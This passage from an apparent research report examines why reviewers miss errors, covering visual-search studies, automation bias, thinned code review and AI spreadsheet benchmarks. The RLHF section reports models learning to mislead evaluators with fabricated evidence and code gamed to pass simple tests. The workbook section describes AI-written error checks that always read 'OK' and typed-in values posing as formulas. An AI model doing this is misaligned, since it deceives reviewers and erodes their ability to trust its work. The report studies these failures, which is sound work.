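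The most recent experiment with radiologists used harder pictures. Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, blended semi-transparent faces into photographs of forests and jungles, making some easy to see and others well camouflaged. Each scene had zero, one or two faces. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per scene to click on each face they found. The researchers made three versions of each main scene, with the easy face, the hard face or both, and showed each participant only one of them.

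Sixty people with no medical training found a hard-to-spot face in 58% of the scenes where it was alone and 48% of those that also had an easy face. Eighteen radiologists recruited at a conference in Vienna found it in 69% and 50%, so their advantage nearly disappeared when there was also an easy face. The researchers thought they needed more than twice as many radiologists, so the size of the radiologists' drop is uncertain. None of the pictures were medical, so the experiment shows how radiologists search unfamiliar images, and they may search X-rays better.

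### Why people miss the second target

Berbaum and colleagues first timed radiologists to test whether they stop searching early. In 1991 they found that radiologists spent as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, but missed more of the real abnormalities when there was also a nodule. These times don't rule out early stopping as the cause, although some later writers thought they did, because they include time spent examining and reporting the nodule. When the group studied CT scans, which consist of many image slices, they timed the slices with the nodule separately from the rest. Readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others.

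Hollingworth and colleagues measured how long participants searched, excluding the time they took to report a face. Untrained participants searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they missed a hard face that was alone, and for 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the hard one. People who searched longer after a find also found more of the hard faces and showed a smaller satisfaction-of-search effect. The researchers conclude that early stopping was a substantial cause of the effect in their task, but this correlation between people could also arise because careful participants both search longer and find more hard faces.

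The mix of scenes gave participants a reason to stop searching after finding an easy face. An easy face appeared in 36 of the 60 scenes, and 12 of those also had a hard face. Of the 24 scenes without an easy face, 12 had a hard one. The chance of a hard face was therefore one in three when there was an easy face and one in two when there wasn't. The participants weren't told these proportions, but they may have picked up on them. For a workbook reviewer, finding one error is instead a reason to expect more, because errors cluster in some workbooks, as they did in the Dartmouth sample.

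People may also miss a second target because they start looking for more of the same. In one experiment that Adamo and colleagues review, people searched simulated luggage for nearly 100 kinds of target. They missed fewer second targets when the two had the same color or belonged together, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the two were identical. They still missed some identical ones, so this can't be the only cause. A reviewer who finds the short salary range in the charity's budget might likewise check other ranges and overlook the laptops, but nobody has tested this with spreadsheets.

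A third explanation is that the first find takes up working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. Cain and Mitroff tested this in 2013 by removing the first target from the screen once the searcher had found it. People missed fewer second targets than when the first target stayed on the screen. In a related experiment, the search ended at the first find. The same display came back a few displays later without that target, and searchers found the remaining target as often as they found one that had been alone from the start.

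*Self-Induced Attentional Blink* connects some misses to a possible cause, a known lapse in which people fail to see a second target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. This probably matters little for documents, because a reviewer takes minutes to get from one error to the next. Keeping a first error in mind while working out its consequences could take up attention for much longer, but that is only a guess.

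Eye-tracking shows whether searchers looked at what they missed. In one study of chest X-rays with a 30-second limit, radiologists looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. People searching displays of Ts and Ls looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that radiologists may look at more of what they miss because they know where to look, or because X-rays are harder to interpret. Similarly, professionals in Bishop and McDaid's study opened the cell with the wrong spending limit twice and left it unchanged.

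### How the choice of trials inflates the effect

To test whether finding one target makes people miss another, psychologists usually count only the displays where the searcher found the easy target first. This leaves out displays where the hard target happened to be easy enough to find first, so the remaining hard targets are harder than average. But the researchers compare them with all the hard targets that appeared alone.

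Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show how this can create an effect from nothing. Suppose people find a hard target 65% of the time when it is alone and an easy one 90% of the time, and that finding one has no influence on finding the other. They will find both in 58.5% of displays with two targets. If they find the easy one first in 80% of those cases, the count of "easy, then hard" is 46.8% of displays. They will find only the easy one in another 31.5%. The usual calculation then gives a rate for the second target of

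46.8 / (46.8 + 31.5) = 60%

This is five percentage points below 65%, although finding the first target did not make people more likely to miss the second. The bias grows as the hard target becomes harder to find and as people find it first more often.

Becker and colleagues replaced the 65% with the rate this calculation predicts if finds are independent. With the new rate, the effect disappeared in two of their own experiments, which had 59 students in all. When they reanalysed the faint-T data from Adamo and colleagues' 2019 experiment, the effect was still clear, but its standardised size (the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people) fell from 1.63 to 0.95 or 0.79, depending on how Becker's team estimated the order of finds.

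Adamo and colleagues had already tried to remove the bias. For every display with two Ts, they made copies with only one, and compared each second target with the same T appearing alone in the same place. This lowered the standardised effect size only to 1.50. Becker and colleagues think the correction was too weak because a T that is hard to find on one occasion may be easy on another, even on an identical display.

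In their 2021 review, Adamo and colleagues accept that the older method exaggerates the effect. They suggest that researchers use the formula from Becker and colleagues, which they say requires two distinct kinds of target and yes-or-no answers. When Hollingworth and colleagues applied the formula in 2026, the effect remained for both groups.

| Searchers and target | Missed when alone | Corrected baseline | Missed after finding another |
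|---|---|---|---|
| Students, faint T | 36% | 38% | 55% |
| Students, black T | 21% | 23% | 45% |
| Untrained adults, hard face | 42% | 45% | 54% |
| Radiologists, hard face | 31% | 34% | 53% |

The corrected baselines for the two groups of students come from the matched displays, a correction Becker and colleagues consider too weak. The baselines for the faces come from the newer formula. The last two rows therefore give the fairest estimates of the effect, about 9 points for untrained adults and 19 for radiologists.

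Hollingworth and colleagues also compared all the scenes that contained the hard face, whatever order people found the faces in. That comparison, which doesn't select trials, gave the drops from 58% to 48% and from 69% to 50%. Many radiology studies also include all cases, so the criticism doesn't apply to them. But Becker and colleagues point to a fracture study in which the effect was not significant over all cases, only in the 85% where the radiologist had reported the other injury.

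*The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* reports two experiments that found no drop in detection of second targets. The measured effect also depends on what people expect. In *Great expectations*, researchers gave two groups different instructions about how many targets to expect. The groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of the time), but the measured satisfaction-of-search effect still differed between them because it also depends on how often people find a target that appears alone.

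### Errors nobody is looking for

People can also miss something in plain view because they are attending to something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, Simons and Chabris asked people to count the passes between basketball players in a video, and many didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2013), Drew, Vo and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists and a group without medical training to look for lung nodules in five sets of CT images. They had put a picture of a gorilla into a few of the slices. Only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the people without medical training did. With so few radiologists, the share of the profession that would notice could be anywhere from about 5% to 37%.

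The radiologists had no reason to look for a gorilla, which is not a medical finding, so the experiment doesn't show that radiologists miss five diseases in six. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviews five papers on radiology, including later experiments in which the unexpected object was a sign of disease, such as a large breast mass.

The evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice the gorilla in the video, and people who read medical images for a living are less prone to such misses in their own field than others. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* mainly argues that expertise can sometimes make inattentional blindness worse. A financial expert may spot a wrong discount rate at once and still overlook a sentence in the same report about a country where the company doesn't operate.

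Unexpected errors can be less strange than a gorilla. For example, a radiologist looking for pneumonia can miss a cancer. *How did I miss that?* uses this example to distinguish such misses from satisfaction of search. The cancer can be the only abnormality in the image, so the radiologist can miss it without having found anything else first.

Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) studied such cases in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog of the incidental finding problem* by asking people without special training to memorise six targets. Three were specific pictures, like the disease a doctor suspects, and three were categories such as "animals". Searchers tend to miss more of the category targets, and the researchers found this hard to get rid of. A grader looking for "anything wrong with this workbook" is also searching for a category, and a much broader one than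 "animals". Looking for a specific error, such as a total that doesn't match the staff list, may be easier.

### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues have studied this since 2005, partly because airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are almost never there.

*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports four experiments on whether people miss targets more often when they are rare. In two of them, the researchers changed how often targets appeared overall, and people missed targets 7 and 8 percentage points more often when they were rare. In the other two, rare and common targets appeared in the same task, and people missed the rare ones 8 and 12 points more often. Adding common targets therefore did not help people find rare ones, and may have made them miss more. If the same is true of documents,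 finding many typing errors in a report would not make a reviewer any better at noticing its one fabricated figure.

Rarity may also help explain why the Danish proofreaders found a smaller share of the errors in the newer newspapers, which had fewer errors. Those errors were probably also harder to find, so the data can't separate the two causes.

If reviewers also miss more errors in documents when errors are rare, most of the detection rates from planted errors are probably too high for nearly correct work, because the test files were full of errors. A grader whose last five deliverables looked fine may read the sixth less carefully. The laboratory results give a reason to expect this, but the size of the effect on document reviewers is unknown.

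### Whether this holds for documents

Few researchers have tested these effects on text. In *Don't blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave physicians and trainee doctors four written radiology reports to interpret. One report contained either a medical examination finding in the wrong place or a quote from the television series *Doctor Who*. The researchers compared how often readers noticed each, and whether training and specialty made a difference. This task is closer to reviewing a deliverable than spotting a gorilla is, but readers can tell from the text alone that a television quote doesn't belong, which isn't true of most fabricated figures.

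The spreadsheet experiments give only indirect evidence on satisfaction of search. Bishop and McDaid's formula with two errors seems to show it, but they didn't test a version with only the multiplication error, so the professionals who left that error in place might have missed it just as often if it had been alone.

Detection rates also don't fall steadily as the number of errors in the file rises. Galletta's accountants and students found about 55% of the errors in spreadsheets with at most two each, while Howe and Simkin's students found 67% of the 43 errors in one workbook. Howe and Simkin's students could not have found so many if they had usually stopped looking after the first few. The files and participants were very different, though, so this comparison could easily hide a smaller drop in detection after the first few finds.

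Those participants were told to find every error, while a grader only has to rank the deliverables. If one of two budgets leaves out an employee's salary and the other looks fine, a second error in the first budget is unlikely to change the ranking. Many graders probably stop looking after they find a serious error, but no study has recorded what they do at that point.

The exponential law from search theory roughly estimates how many errors a grader would miss by stopping. Suppose a deliverable has several errors, each of which takes an average of 60 minutes to find, and the grader has 50 minutes to check it.

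| Errors in the deliverable | Average share found, searching for the full 50 minutes | Average share found, stopping after the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 41% |
| 5 | 57% | 20% |

The last column is a worst case, because it assumes every grader stops immediately. The 16-point difference in the row for two errors is within the range of 9 to 19 points that Hollingworth and colleagues measured for hard faces. The match is probably a coincidence, since their searchers rarely stopped immediately and the two faces were not equally hard to find.

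Researchers could test this directly by preparing one copy of the charity's budget with only the wrong travel calculation and another with both that error and the short salary range, then comparing how many reviewers notice the travel error in each. The test would need many reviewers because each could judge only one copy, while the people who searched for faces saw up to 60 scenes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 58% to 48%, the researchers would need about 370 reviewers per copy, or more than 1,300 hours of expert time at GDPval's average of 109 minutes per grading. Detecting a drop as large as the radiologists', from 69% to 50%, would take about 110 reviewers per copy.

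## Studies of people reviewing AI-written work

Attention research helps explain why reviewers miss errors in anyone's work. With AI-made work, they may also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough, or because the errors are harder to see, for example when the model writes convincingly around them. Graders in a blinded test like GDPval aren't told which work is AI-made, so automation bias should be much weaker there than in an office where a manager has just asked a chatbot for a report, but errors that are hard to see are a problem in both settings.

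### Teachers and a wrong grade with an AI label

The experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested trust in an AI almost in isolation from other factors. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise already graded 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. They told about half the teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI grader had. They published their study plan in advance.

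The grade of 5 was too harsh in one version of the exercise, where four of the five answers were correct and the fair grade was 8. It was too lenient in the other, where only one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. A list next to the exercise marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers.

The researchers measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one, in points.

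| Version | Average gap, colleague's grade | Average gap, AI's grade | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 |

Teachers corrected overly harsh grades less when they thought an AI had given them. The headline result, a 22% larger gap, is the adjusted difference of 0.300 divided by the baseline of 1.384. The adjustment accounts for teachers' subject, county, experience and other characteristics. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference is 0.104 to 0.496, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 8% to 36%. Without the adjustment, the averages differ by only 0.200, or about 14%.

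When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. But when the researchers analysed both versions together, the effect of the label differed significantly between them.

The teachers left much of the error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. A teacher who kept the harsh 5 would have had a gap of 3 points. The average gap was 46% of that when the grade carried a colleague's name and 53% when it carried the AI's, so the AI label added 7 percentage points, or 10 using the adjusted difference. Hiding the AI's identity would therefore have removed only a small part of the problem. These averages don't give a detection rate, because an average gap of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher moved the grade halfway or that half corrected it fully and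 the others changed nothing.

Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers for their views of the grader. They estimate that views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and views of its responsibility for about 47%. The total exceeds 100% because they estimated each share separately. This explanation is less certain than the main result. Teachers answered these questions after grading, so some may have called the AI able because they had just accepted its grade. Teachers also rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because they thought it more able.

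The effect was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or were confident with technology. It was small among the others. The researchers warn that some of these differences could be due to chance. If they are real, being comfortable with AI does not protect against trusting it too much.

Counting ticks on a list is far easier than finding a wrong total in a workbook, so the experiment is weak evidence of how many errors a GDPval grader would find. But it shows that experts can leave an error uncorrected even when all the evidence against it is on the page. The teachers also had little reason to be careful, since the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, whatever grade the teacher chose.

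### Doctors, consultants and fact-checkers

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected the errors before "sending" the replies.

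The 20 physicians each reviewed four faulty drafts and, on average, left two thirds of them uncorrected. Only one physician fixed all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, which makes at least 52 misses out of 80 chances. The two-thirds average works out to about 53 misses, so the four errors must have been about equally hard to catch, and one unfairly hard error can't explain the result.

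A detection rate of one third is about half the 60% average in the spreadsheet experiments, even though the drafts were only short messages. The physicians knew that an AI had written the drafts, and 90% of them agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four physicians considered the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. This looks like automation bias, but no comparison group edited replies written by a human colleague, so it's unclear whether the physicians would have caught more errors in a person's drafts. Some may also have noticed a problem and decided that it didn't need fixing.

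Lijo describes a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) in which consultants used a model to do the work as well as check it. On tasks the model was good at, they finished 25% faster than consultants without it. The researchers also chose one task in advance because the model handled it badly, though it looked like ordinary consulting work. Consultants with the model were faster on that task too, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

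The 19-point drop comes from a task chosen to produce errors, so it isn't an estimate of how often AI makes consultants wrong in general. Lijo points out that over-trust is only one possible explanation. In his model, workers who know exactly how often the AI is wrong will also check little if they have little to lose from a mistake, as could easily be true of participants in an experiment. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the stakes or tell some participants the model's true error rate.

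People can also trust an AI too little. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher describes giving fact-checkers an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have done alone, so they must have given its estimate too little weight.

If a GDPval grader guesses from the style which deliverable is the AI's, that could push the AI's win rate up or down. A grader who trusts AI might skip checks on that deliverable, while one who distrusts AI might check it more closely than the human's work.

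### Police supervisors who didn't know which reports were AI-made

Reviewers who don't know whether AI wrote a document are in a position closer to that of GDPval graders. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, and colleagues asked 92 American police supervisors to review 80 reports from an earlier randomised trial without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors, who had been responsible for approving reports for 21.8 years on average, produced 354 sets of ratings. According to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-drafted police reports, officers had used Draft One, a product of the police equipment company Axon, for 20 of the 80 reports.

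The supervisors did no better than chance at telling AI-assisted reports from those written without AI. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, enough to move an average report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th. Their overall ratings didn't differ reliably between the two kinds, and they approved about 22% of each.

The lower accuracy ratings are weaker evidence than their p-value of 0.038 may suggest, because accuracy was one of six aspects of quality the researchers compared. If there were no real differences and the six aspects were independent, at least one result that strong would occur about 21% of the time. The AI-assisted reports were also rated lower on all six aspects, which would happen by chance only 3% of the time if the aspects were independent. They probably aren't, since a supervisor who dislikes a report may mark it down on everything. The ratings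 are also impressions of accuracy, not counts of errors against a record of what happened.

The equal approval rates are also uncertain. If the supervisors' 354 ratings were spread evenly over the reports, only about 89 were for AI-assisted ones, so the true approval rates could differ by up to about 10 percentage points in either direction.

The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete but approved them just as often. Draft One works only from the officer's body-camera transcript, so its drafts leave out anything the transcript doesn't contain. Adams and colleagues interpret the results as a failure of oversight, while the ACLU takes them as evidence that experienced managers recognised that the AI reports were worse.

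A win rate also depends only on graders' final verdicts. A GDPval grader can notice that the AI's memo is less accurate than the human's and still prefer it for its layout or clarity, in which case the win rate doesn't reflect the problem the grader found. Detection rates alone therefore aren't enough to work out how far errors lower a win rate, because graders also decide how much each error counts.

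Other reviewers have done a little better at recognising AI work. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study in which Kaur and colleagues showed 49 clinicians 20 replies to patients, half by doctors and half by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. The clinicians recognised 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', probably in part because they tended to guess "AI". The average of the two rates is 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The clinicians rated the AI's replies as more readable and more empathetic, and found no significant difference in accuracy.

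### Wrong answers that are hard to see

Reviewers may also miss AI errors because training has made the errors more convincing. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If people approve some wrong answers because they look right, the model can learn to produce more convincing wrong answers.

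Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) leads models to mislead people. They trained small models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which. In the reading task, 35 Upwork freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's choice and its argument for it, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

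The training made the evaluators approve more outputs but barely made the outputs more correct. The table shows how the evaluators' mistakes changed.

| Task and training signal | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of answers to the same kind of question | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
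| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The paper's abstract gives the increases in the last column as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points. A rise from 41.0% to 65.1% is a relative increase of 59%. The researchers calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that evaluators judged wrong answers to the same questions.

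On the reading task, the evaluators had three minutes per passage, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 English words. Nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes, so the evaluators had to search for the relevant part or rely on the model's argument. In the first row of the table, 58.5% of judgments were wrong after training, which is worse than chance. A GDPval grader has far more time, but a multi-file deliverable is also much longer than one passage, and the grader may rely on its summary in the same way.

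Evaluators described how the trained models had misled them. On the reading task, the models supported wrong answers with cherry-picked or fabricated evidence, consistent but untrue arguments, and subtle mistakes about cause and effect. On the programming task, their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and some wrong programs passed every test the evaluator had written.

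The programming result is partly a product of the study's design. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people usually check a program with a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. They then found that people who use simple tests accept more of its wrong programs. The reward is a fair imitation of how people check programs, but training on it isn't the same as training on real human approval.

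The general preferences in the second row are closer to GDPval. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see answers from two models and say which is better. GDPval graders also compare work in pairs, though Chatbot Arena users have no particular expertise and choose their own questions. If a company trained a model on graders' preferences between deliverables, the model might win more comparisons partly by making its errors harder to notice. Its win rate would then rise faster than the quality of its work.

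Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 and DeepSeek Coder models with about seven billion parameters, which are far weaker than the systems now used for professional work. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often an expert would accept a wrong figure from a current model. The mechanism could still apply to stronger models, since it requires only that reviewers sometimes reward convincing errors. Ordinary editing can have a similar effect without any training, as it probably did in the Danish newspapers.

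The fabricated average in the charity's memo is an error of this kind, because a reader who accepts that the office is thrifty has no reason to doubt the figure. Blinding can't keep a grader from missing errors like that.

### Code review with twice as much to review

In ordinary work, reviewers also have to keep up with how much AI produces, and software companies' records show what happens when they can't. Programmers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged into the product. If the change turns out to be bad, someone can revert (undo) it.

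He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Their data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and by then AI had written about 90% of them.

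| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. If the comment shares in the table cover the same period as this growth, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number without one roughly quadrupled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

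The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they say they can't rule out some loss of quality. The revert rate is a weak measure of missed bugs because a bug counts only if someone finds it, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of fixing the bug with a new one.

The researchers estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, after accounting for differences between developers. They couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old bugs or for bugs in new AI-written code. They also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 7 or 14 days. This comparison covers only fixes by the same developer in the same part of the company's code, and bugs can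 take much longer than two weeks to appear.

The merge rate is an even weaker measure of bugs. The share of changes that were merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reviewers may have rejected more bad code, or authors may have abandoned more attempts because AI made new ones easy to produce.

Reviews seem to have become thinner mainly because reviewers had too much code to check, rather than because they trusted AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were as likely as the others to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. Reviewers therefore appear to have looked at AI-written code at least as closely as at other code.

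*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks how many comments human reviewers write per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, this rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% for those without. Since the rate fell for both, AI authorship alone is an unlikely cause, though some of the pull requests without traces may also contain AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, AI-assisted work in particular gets less review. It found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

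Unlike these code reviewers, GDPval graders can't skip a deliverable, because OpenAI pays them to judge each one. The code-review figures therefore matter more for how companies use a published win rate than for the win rate itself. OpenAI's estimate of the time AI saves assumes that an expert reviews every output. At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human review by the end, and about four fifths had no human comment. A company that treated reports and spreadsheets the same way would save more time than the estimate suggests, but would also send out errors that a GDPval grader might have caught.

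## What strict checks find in AI-made workbooks, reports and slides

The number of errors a reviewer misses depends partly on how many the work contains. Researchers estimate this for AI-made work by grading each piece against a fixed list of criteria and passing it only if it meets all of them, or nearly all. The share that passes is the strict pass rate. In tests published in 2026, the best AI systems had strict pass rates between 16% and 38%. Most of these tests use spreadsheets, many of them financial models, and there is much less evidence on reports and slides.

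### Answers about a workbook

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations on 70 requests that professionals in 13 fields wrote about a workbook or data file. The files hold 2.18 million filled cells in total. Each model had up to an hour with the file and tools for reading it. The professionals also wrote 791 criteria, about 11 per request, and an AI judge that could open the file checked each answer against them.

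On September 30, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the highest strict pass rate, 38.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 30.3%, and the median configuration passed 19.3% of attempts. An answer can fail even when most of it is right, because small error rates compound across criteria as they do across the formulas in a workbook. With 11 independent and equally hard criteria, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 40% of attempts, and one that met each 86% of the time would pass about 19%.

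The professionals started from work on which AI models had already failed, so the pass rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary requests. The test also grades only the text of the answer and ignores any file the model makes. It therefore measures how well models read workbooks, whereas GDPval graders judge finished files.

One of the public tasks shows how an answer can fail without looking wrong. The task is to make a table of "tenancies with discounts ending or actionable breaks", meaning tenancies where a rent discount is about to end or the tenant can leave early. The six tenancies that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 listed all belonged in the table, but it left out three that qualify only because the tenant can leave early. Those three are on a separate sheet of break clauses, and a filter hides one of them.

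A reviewer who reads only the answer sees a tidy table with six correct rows. Checking off the items in the request doesn't reveal the omission, because the request asked for a table and the answer contains one. To find what was left out, the reviewer has to open the second sheet, clear the filter and test every tenancy against both conditions, which is most of the original task.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra recommended two products that looked equally ready on the main status sheet, and said the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet does, and it shows that only one of the two products is cleared. This is a material error because a company could act on the recommendation, and a reviewer can disprove the claim only by finding that sheet.

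### Finished workbooks

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) had AI systems build 101 financial models from scratch. Each system received a workbook with instructions, assumptions and questions, plus a guide to the house style. The researchers estimate that the longest task would take an experienced modeler 33 hours. A workbook passes if it answers every question correctly and fails no more than eight of the other criteria, which include stating units and keeping typed numbers out of formulas.

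The allowance of eight exists because the AI judge sometimes flags work that is fine. With it, a perfect workbook would pass about 95% of the time. The judge also missed 11% of the violations that experts found when they graded 12 of the workbooks themselves, so Poeltl and colleagues treat their pass rates as upper bounds. The best system, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, passed 16% of the tasks in October 2026.

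Wrong answers matter more than the layout and flexibility failures found in many workbooks, which a client may not mind. On tasks of medium difficulty or above, the most accurate system answered every question correctly in 59% of its workbooks, and on the hardest tasks the best result was 45%. A reviewer who received one of these workbooks would therefore have at least a 40% chance of getting one with a wrong answer. That answer might be one of many to check, since a single task can have 130 questions.

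For an earlier test, *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), financial experts built complete workbooks from company filings and other business data, then removed parts or planted errors. The AI system had to restore or repair the workbooks, and in most tasks it passed only if every cell matched the original. In June 2026, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 34.9% of 321 tasks. In the financial modeling tasks, it correctly filled or changed an average of 90% of the required cells, but only 34% of its workbooks were entirely correct.

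The test includes 100 debugging tasks similar to the spreadsheet experiments on people. The workbooks contain planted errors of ten kinds, including double counting and wrong signs, and the model has to find them without being told where they are. Claude Opus 4.6 restored about half of the affected cells and fully repaired 12 of the 100 workbooks. Bishop and McDaid's professionals corrected 72% of the errors in their workbook, but it had three sheets, while the workbooks in this test average 21. The two rates also measure different things, since the first is a share of cells and the second a share of errors, and one error can affect many cells.

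In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on 259 of the same tasks, leaving out those that involve charts. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 produced 777 workbooks, of which 190 (24%) passed a cell-by-cell check. In another 312 (40%), fewer than 80% of the cells the model had to change were correct. Of the workbooks Astra produced for 242 of the tasks, 61 passed and 105 had fewer than 80% of those cells correct.

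| Test | Date of scores | What a pass requires | Model | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.xlsx | September 2026 | A text answer that meets every criterion | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% |
| MBABench-2.0 | October 2026 | A new workbook with every answer right and few other faults | GPT-6 Astra | 16% |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | June 2026 | A restored or repaired workbook that matches the original | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
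| SpreadsheetBench 2 tasks, in RubricCraft | October 2026 | Nearly the same | GPT-6 Astra | 25% |

Astra's 25% doesn't show that it is worse at spreadsheets than the older Claude Opus 4.6, because the two groups of researchers used different tasks and gave the models different software. Poeltl and colleagues found that the number of tasks the same model passed varied greatly with the product it ran in, although its numerical accuracy varied much less.

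### Correct numbers in a faulty workbook

A workbook can show the right answer and still be built incorrectly. In *MBABench*, an earlier test by some of the same researchers (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), experts inspected workbooks made by several AI products. ChatGPT Pro and the Claude and ChatGPT add-ins for Excel tended to type in results where formulas belonged. The typed numbers were usually correct, so the models had probably done the calculations elsewhere.

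On a printout, a typed total looks the same as one calculated by a formula. But if the charity's budget had typed totals, a manager who lowered the grant by 10% would see no change in them. A financial model has to recalculate when its inputs change, because managers and clients try out their own assumptions before they decide.

One of Claude's workbooks in the same test had a wrong formula that gave the right result. The formula was supposed to add up earnings over four quarters, but its range was off by one. The quarterly figures were so close together that the answer still came out as expected. A checker that compared only values would have passed it, and so would a reviewer who recalculated the answer from the source. The AI judge flagged the formula. Overall, this judge agreed with experts on 92% of 408 verdicts, though it missed some errors and flagged some correct work.

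Checks inside a workbook can mislead a reviewer too. In dozens of the workbooks that Poeltl and colleagues collected, the main error indicator could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. Grok 4.6 wrote an indicator that uses COUNTIF to count cells containing "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. When a check breaks, its cell contains an error value instead of "FAIL", so COUNTIF skips it. In another workbook, Astra set a forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

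Some errors appear only after Excel recalculates the file. A program can write a formula into a workbook without calculating its result, and the workbooks that Hasanbeig and colleagues collected were saved this way. An AI judge reading such a file has to calculate the results itself, and it may pick up old values from the workbook the model started with. The researchers therefore had the same judge grade 242 of Astra's workbooks twice, once as the model submitted them and once after recalculation in Excel.

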